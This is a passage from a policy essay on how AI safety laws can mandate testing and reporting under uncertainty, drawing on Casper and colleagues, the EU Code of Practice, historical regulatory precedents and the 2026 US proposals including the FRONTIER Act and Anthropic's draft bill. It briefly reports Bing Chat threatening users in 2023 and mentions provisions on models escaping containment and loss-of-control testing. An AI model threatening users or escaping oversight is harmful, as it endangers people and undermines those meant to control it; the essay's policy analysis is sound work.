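Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that when a risk is poorly understood, regulation's first aim should be to produce evidence about it. This is a reason to reject premise 1, because a duty can then be worthwhile before anyone knows whether the act it requires makes a model safer.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their AI systems, from process rules, which limit how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They concede that limited scientific understanding can justify postponing a substantive rule. They argue that it does not justify postponing process rules, because these rules supply the missing information and usually cost companies much less.

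The imaginary VirusLab rule combines a substantive rule, the ban on releasing a model that scores above 60%, with a process rule, the duty to run the test with fixed settings and report the score. A law could include the duty without the ban. If a later trial found that a model with a score of 70% gave novices no help, researchers would learn something about the benchmark and could compare that model with every other model tested in the same way. They would learn much less if each developer used its own private test.

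The paper proposes 15 duties and policies. They differ in how much measurement they need.

| What it needs | Proposals |
|---|---|
| No measure of risk | Government AI institutes, registration of models, basic facts about each model, records of computing use, descriptions of security measures, shutdown procedures, access to all these documents, whistleblower protection, incident reports |
| A judgement about risk, which may be rough | Internal risk assessments, independent risk assessments, plans to reduce risks, monitoring reports after release |
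| Documents that a court can compare | Power for courts to compare a developer's documentation with its competitors' |
| A working technical method | Labels on AI-generated content |

Nine of the 15 duties need no measure of risk. Developers can also carry out the four in the second row with imperfect tests, provided they report what they did and how uncertain the result is. Labelling is the exception, because no single marking technique yet meets the EU's standard.

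Casper and colleagues use the same reasoning to defend compute thresholds. A badly chosen threshold causes some unnecessary paperwork if crossing it only obliges a company to register its model, but the mistake is much more serious if crossing it stops a release. They call the paperwork risk "practically negligible" compared with the risks from AI. That is fair for registration but less so for independent assessments, which take up money and scarce experts.

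Without a legal duty, companies also have reasons not to create evidence. The paper quotes legal advice that warns engineers against describing dangers in emails, because an opposing lawyer could show the emails to a jury. It also cites Microsoft's Bing Chat, which sometimes threatened its users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause, although other developers could have learned from one.

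Casper and colleagues are suspicious of calls for more evidence, which tobacco and fossil fuel companies used for decades to delay regulation. They point out that five of the 17 people who wrote a prominent 2024 article in favour of evidence-based AI policy had industry ties that the article didn't disclose. These ties are a reason to check the article's claims carefully, but they don't refute them. The article asked for strong evidence only before "highly committal" policy, so the two groups may disagree less about evidence than about which duties count as highly committal.

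The reply shows that premise 1 is false for duties to record and report, but it doesn't justify a pass mark. Casper and colleagues mostly leave the contents of the documents open. Experience with the EU's training summaries suggests they should have asked for more detail, because developers who could answer in prose produced summaries that were hard to compare.

California's SB 53 follows similar reasoning. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on the law, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench ineffective policies, while those that wait may leave society exposed. The report presents SB 53's disclosure duties as a way to ease this dilemma, because they produce evidence for later policies. As it implements the law, California must still decide, among other things, how detailed developers' safety frameworks have to be.

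### Failures of open-ended duties and of fixed tests

Premise 4 compares the harm from a poor fixed test with the harm from letting developers choose, and both harms have been documented.

If a duty contains undefined terms, the company has to interpret them. In 2023, Google promised the US government that it would publish reports on significant new models. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a report and explained that the release was experimental. Google published the report about three weeks later. The promise was voluntary, but a law with equally loose wording would leave the same room for interpretation.

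Self-assessment can fail even in an industry with very detailed rules. The US aviation regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work for the 737 MAX. In its original safety assessment, Boeing stated that a new flight-control system could move part of the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time, but the final version could move it by 2.5 degrees. Two crashes involving the system killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The case is evidence more about who does the assessing than about how specific the rules are, and it suggests that a detailed testing rule would achieve little if nobody outside the company checked the result.

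Fixed tests encourage companies to improve exactly what the tests measure. In 2012, an American insurers' institute began crashing cars into a barrier at the front corner on the driver's side, and manufacturers strengthened their cars in response. Four years later, the institute tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had earned its top rating for the driver's side. Only one protected the passenger equally well. The test had made drivers safer, but buyers could learn little from its rating about how well a car protected passengers.

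A uniform test can also burden small companies more than large ones. After several recalls of toys containing lead, Congress required independent laboratory tests for children's products in 2008. A large manufacturer could spread the cost of a test over a million toys, but someone who made 50 wooden trains could not. Congress created exemptions for small producers in 2011.

The fire at Grenfell Tower in London, which killed 72 people in 2017, involved both kinds of failure. English building regulations set the open goal that external walls must "adequately resist the spread of fire". Official guidance suggested that builders could meet it with materials rated "Class 0" in small tests of their surface. In 2001, panels of the type later used on Grenfell burned violently in a large government-commissioned test. The government kept the results confidential and left Class 0 in the guidance. The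 public inquiry also found that manufacturers had manipulated tests and misled buyers. In 2018, the government banned combustible materials in the outer walls of tall residential buildings.

The open goal didn't protect the residents because builders treated passing the weak test as enough. A lawmaker who prescribes an imperfect AI test could avoid this by stating that a pass doesn't prove compliance, so that the developer remains responsible for dangers the test misses. A harmonised standard under the AI Act would work less well here because developers who follow it are presumed to comply.

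Premise 4 is therefore too general. A fixed test is likely to do more harm than an open duty if passing protects the developer from further questions and officials are slow to replace the test. If the test is only a minimum requirement, its main drawbacks are the time it takes and the false confidence it may give the public. Open duties work worst when the regulator lacks the staff to challenge what companies write, as is now the case at the AI Office.

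### Whether developers could comply

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, concluded in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that large companies could comply with nearly all of the heaviest duties in that draft of the EU's code. He estimated that a company already taking reasonable steps to assess major risks would need at most about three more people: a programme manager, a lawyer and an engineer. This is one expert's judgement, not a measured cost, but the largest developers could easily afford even ten extra staff.

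The exception was the draft's numerical target for the highest risks. The hours that engineers spent drawing out a model's abilities, known as elicitation, were to average 75% of the hours spent on the company's largest project unrelated to safety. If 200 engineers were building the next model, the equivalent of 150 would have had to work on elicitation. Brundage suspected that the drafters had underestimated how large such projects were, and added that companies can't cleanly separate safety work from other work. The final Code instead calls for adequate resources.

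Brundage also objected to a target that required assessments of a company's safety framework to "yield a positive result", which would give the company a reason to steer its assessors towards praise. Like the first target, which demanded an unrealistic amount of work, this one looked objective despite its flaw. The draft was also much more lenient towards small companies and open-source developers. It expected none of them to do exploratory safety research, while large companies had to spend 10% of their research hours on it. Brundage found this difference hard to justify on safety grounds.

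Industry was more critical. In February 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, called the Code's requirements unworkable and technically unfeasible. CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, objected to the external risk assessments in the next draft and said that the transparency and copyright duties threatened trade secrets. It called the final version a disproportionate burden. Most of these complaints are about cost and secrecy, so they bear on whether the duties are proportionate but don't show that developers can't perform them. Amazon and Google later signed the final Code, which suggests that they expected to be able to comply.

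Brundage warned that feasible duties can still be counterproductive. If a developer's safety staff spend time rewriting existing reports in a slightly different format, they have less time for safety work, and their colleagues may come to see safety as paperwork. Brundage suggested letting developers reuse their published system cards, or having outside assessors join a company as "employees for a week" every few months and report on what they find.

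### The American car emission limits of 1970

Lawmakers have sometimes set standards that no company could yet meet. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons from new cars by 90% by the 1975 model year, and nitrogen oxides by 90% a year later. Congress based the figure on estimates of how clean the air needed to be, and no manufacturer had a production car that could meet it. Carmakers faced a penalty of up to $10,000 for each car that did not comply.

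In 1972 the Environmental Protection Agency refused carmakers' request for more time, but a federal court sent the decision back in early 1973. The agency then granted a one-year delay and set weaker interim limits, which were still strict enough that manufacturers fitted most 1975 cars with catalytic converters. Congress and the agency postponed the full limits several more times.

| Pollutant | Original limit (grams per mile) | Original model year | When the limit took effect |
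|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 1981, with some waivers |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | Phased in from 1994, after a limit of 1.0 from 1981 |

The law worked, though much later than Congress had intended. The agency says that new cars now emit 98% to 99% less of most of these pollutants than 1960s cars. The delays also show the limits of a severe penalty, since officials were unlikely to shut down the industry by fining every new car $10,000.

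The precedent supports ambitious targets for AI only where someone can measure progress. Officials could put a car on rollers, drive it through a set routine and weigh the pollutants in its exhaust. Engineers could therefore tell whether a new design was closer to the limit, and the agency could set interim limits that were difficult but achievable. The test had weaknesses, as Volkswagen's cheating later showed, but it was good enough to guide engineers for 20 years.

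If a law required developers to cut a model's contribution to the risk of a biological attack by 90%, nobody could tell whether they had complied, because nobody could establish the starting figure. Numerical targets are better suited to marking AI-generated images. An inspector could crop and compress 10,000 marked images and count how many a detector still recognised, so a law could raise the required share every year.

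### Ways to add detail over time

Lawmakers can write a law that becomes more specific as measurement improves, rather than prescribing a test permanently or leaving the method open. Four designs for such a law differ mainly in what happens if officials fail to act.

| Design | How it works | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Review clause | Officials must reconsider a requirement at set intervals | The old requirement stays in force |
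| Regulator's protocol | The law sets the goal and lets a regulator prescribe the method later | Developers continue to choose their own methods |
| Expiry date | The requirement ends on a set date unless officials renew it | The requirement disappears |
| Minimum test | Everyone runs a common test, and each developer must add whatever else its model needs | The common test becomes less informative, but the wider duty remains |

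The Commission has been slow to update the EU's compute threshold, which shows the weakness of review clauses. An expiry date puts more pressure on officials. American legislators proposed one for a different purpose in a draft bill of June 2026, which would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). An expiry date on a test would automatically remove an obsolete benchmark, but it could also remove a good one if legislators were too busy to renew it.

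Combining the designs avoids some of these problems. A regulator could require all developers to run VirusLab and report the score for two years, and also impose a general duty to assess biological risk. If the regulator forgot to renew the test, the general duty would still require developers to assess the risk by other means. The proposed public register of state-of-the-art methods could serve a similar purpose if someone kept it up to date.

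Brundage proposed updating the Code every quarter, with developers allowed to follow the previous version for one more quarter. To stop the rules from growing indefinitely, he suggested a 50-page limit, or a yearly duty to delete rules or justify keeping them. Quarterly updates would suit reporting forms and test settings, but a quarter is too short to validate a new test of biological risk. Even METR's ambitious proposed schedule has trials with people only about every six months.

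The order of the steps also matters. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises an OpenAI policy framework for reading as a list of obligations when it is a sequence "with unstated prerequisites". For example, a developer can't hire a licensed evaluator until a regulator has decided who qualifies for a licence.

### The American proposals of autumn 2026

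The main bill in Congress, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), uses several of these designs. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and places duties on developers above certain levels of revenue and AI spending. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for a yearly independent audit of whether they had done so.

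The bill names no test, so it is at about level 3 on the VirusLab scale, but it would allow officials to move towards level 4. An under secretary in the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for the frameworks and would review them at least once a year. The same official would license independent organisations to assess the largest developers, and would set minimum requirements for those assessments. Each applicant would have to submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods it planned to use, and explain how it would keep them current. A licensed organisation would lose its licence if technology made its methods obsolete.

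This arrangement gives evaluators a strong reason to replace outdated tests, and Congress wouldn't have to vote on each change. But it requires evaluators to judge whether a developer's precautions are adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both, and nobody can yet estimate those probabilities well. Competent organisations might also hesitate to apply, because an evaluator could lose its licence if a model it had verified fell short of this standard, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy.

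Another flaw in the bill's review of thresholds is that officials may raise the compute threshold but not lower it. They must reconsider it every two years and take better algorithms into account. But if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with a tenth of the compute, officials could not change the threshold to cover those models.

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October, would leave less room for later detail. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours of completing an assessment. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more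 than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, finds Anthropic's bill much weaker than the other. Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or define what counts as a safe model. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the department's view or the evaluators'. Since the bill would also override state laws on frontier AI, only Congress could add stricter rules. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research organisation LawAI, expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

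The bill's requirement to show an imminent risk is especially hard to meet with current measurement methods. Anthropic itself tightened its safeguards in 2025 because it couldn't rule out that a model was dangerous, and a government with the same evidence would probably fail to convince a court under this bill. Hashim still considers the draft's provisions on security, models that escape containment and automated AI research better than those in the FRONTIER Act. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the language on state laws.

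A month later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took a different position. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of progress across the industry. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that government agencies, or third parties they license, would test models for biological, cybersecurity and loss-of-control risks. The government could block a release or internal training through a defined administrative process.

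These principles are at about level 3 and are closer to the FRONTIER Act than to Anthropic's own draft. Embedded evaluators with roughly the same access as employees resemble Brundage's proposal. They don't depend on a standard test, because someone on site can notice problems that a benchmark doesn't cover. The speed limit depends much more on measurement. One option is a waiting period before a model with "significantly greater capabilities" may help to build its successors. Anthropic already waits 14 days after training each model. An inspector can count the days, but a law would also have to define a significant increase in capability, which is much harder to measure.

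Amodei also wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and thinks complying with it shouldn't protect a company from liability. A poor federal test would then do less harm, because a developer that passed it could still face stricter state rules or a lawsuit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees on both points but considers even Anthropic's best practices badly inadequate for the risks ahead.

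Some critics doubt that a developer should design the rules. In an earlier essay, Amodei compared independent monitoring of Anthropic to banking supervision. Karpf (2026) replied in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. The November principles partly meet this objection because they would make outside evaluation compulsory and let the government block models.

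People who want less regulation also resist. President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, as Stanton notes, and *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that industry groups were among the opponents of the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act. Strict rules could also favour large developers, which can absorb costs that would ruin a small competitor. The FRONTIER Act limits this danger by applying its licensed assessments only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the reception of Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic as chilly.

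LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in a House committee. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers and have promised to make AI a priority, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto any regulation they pass.
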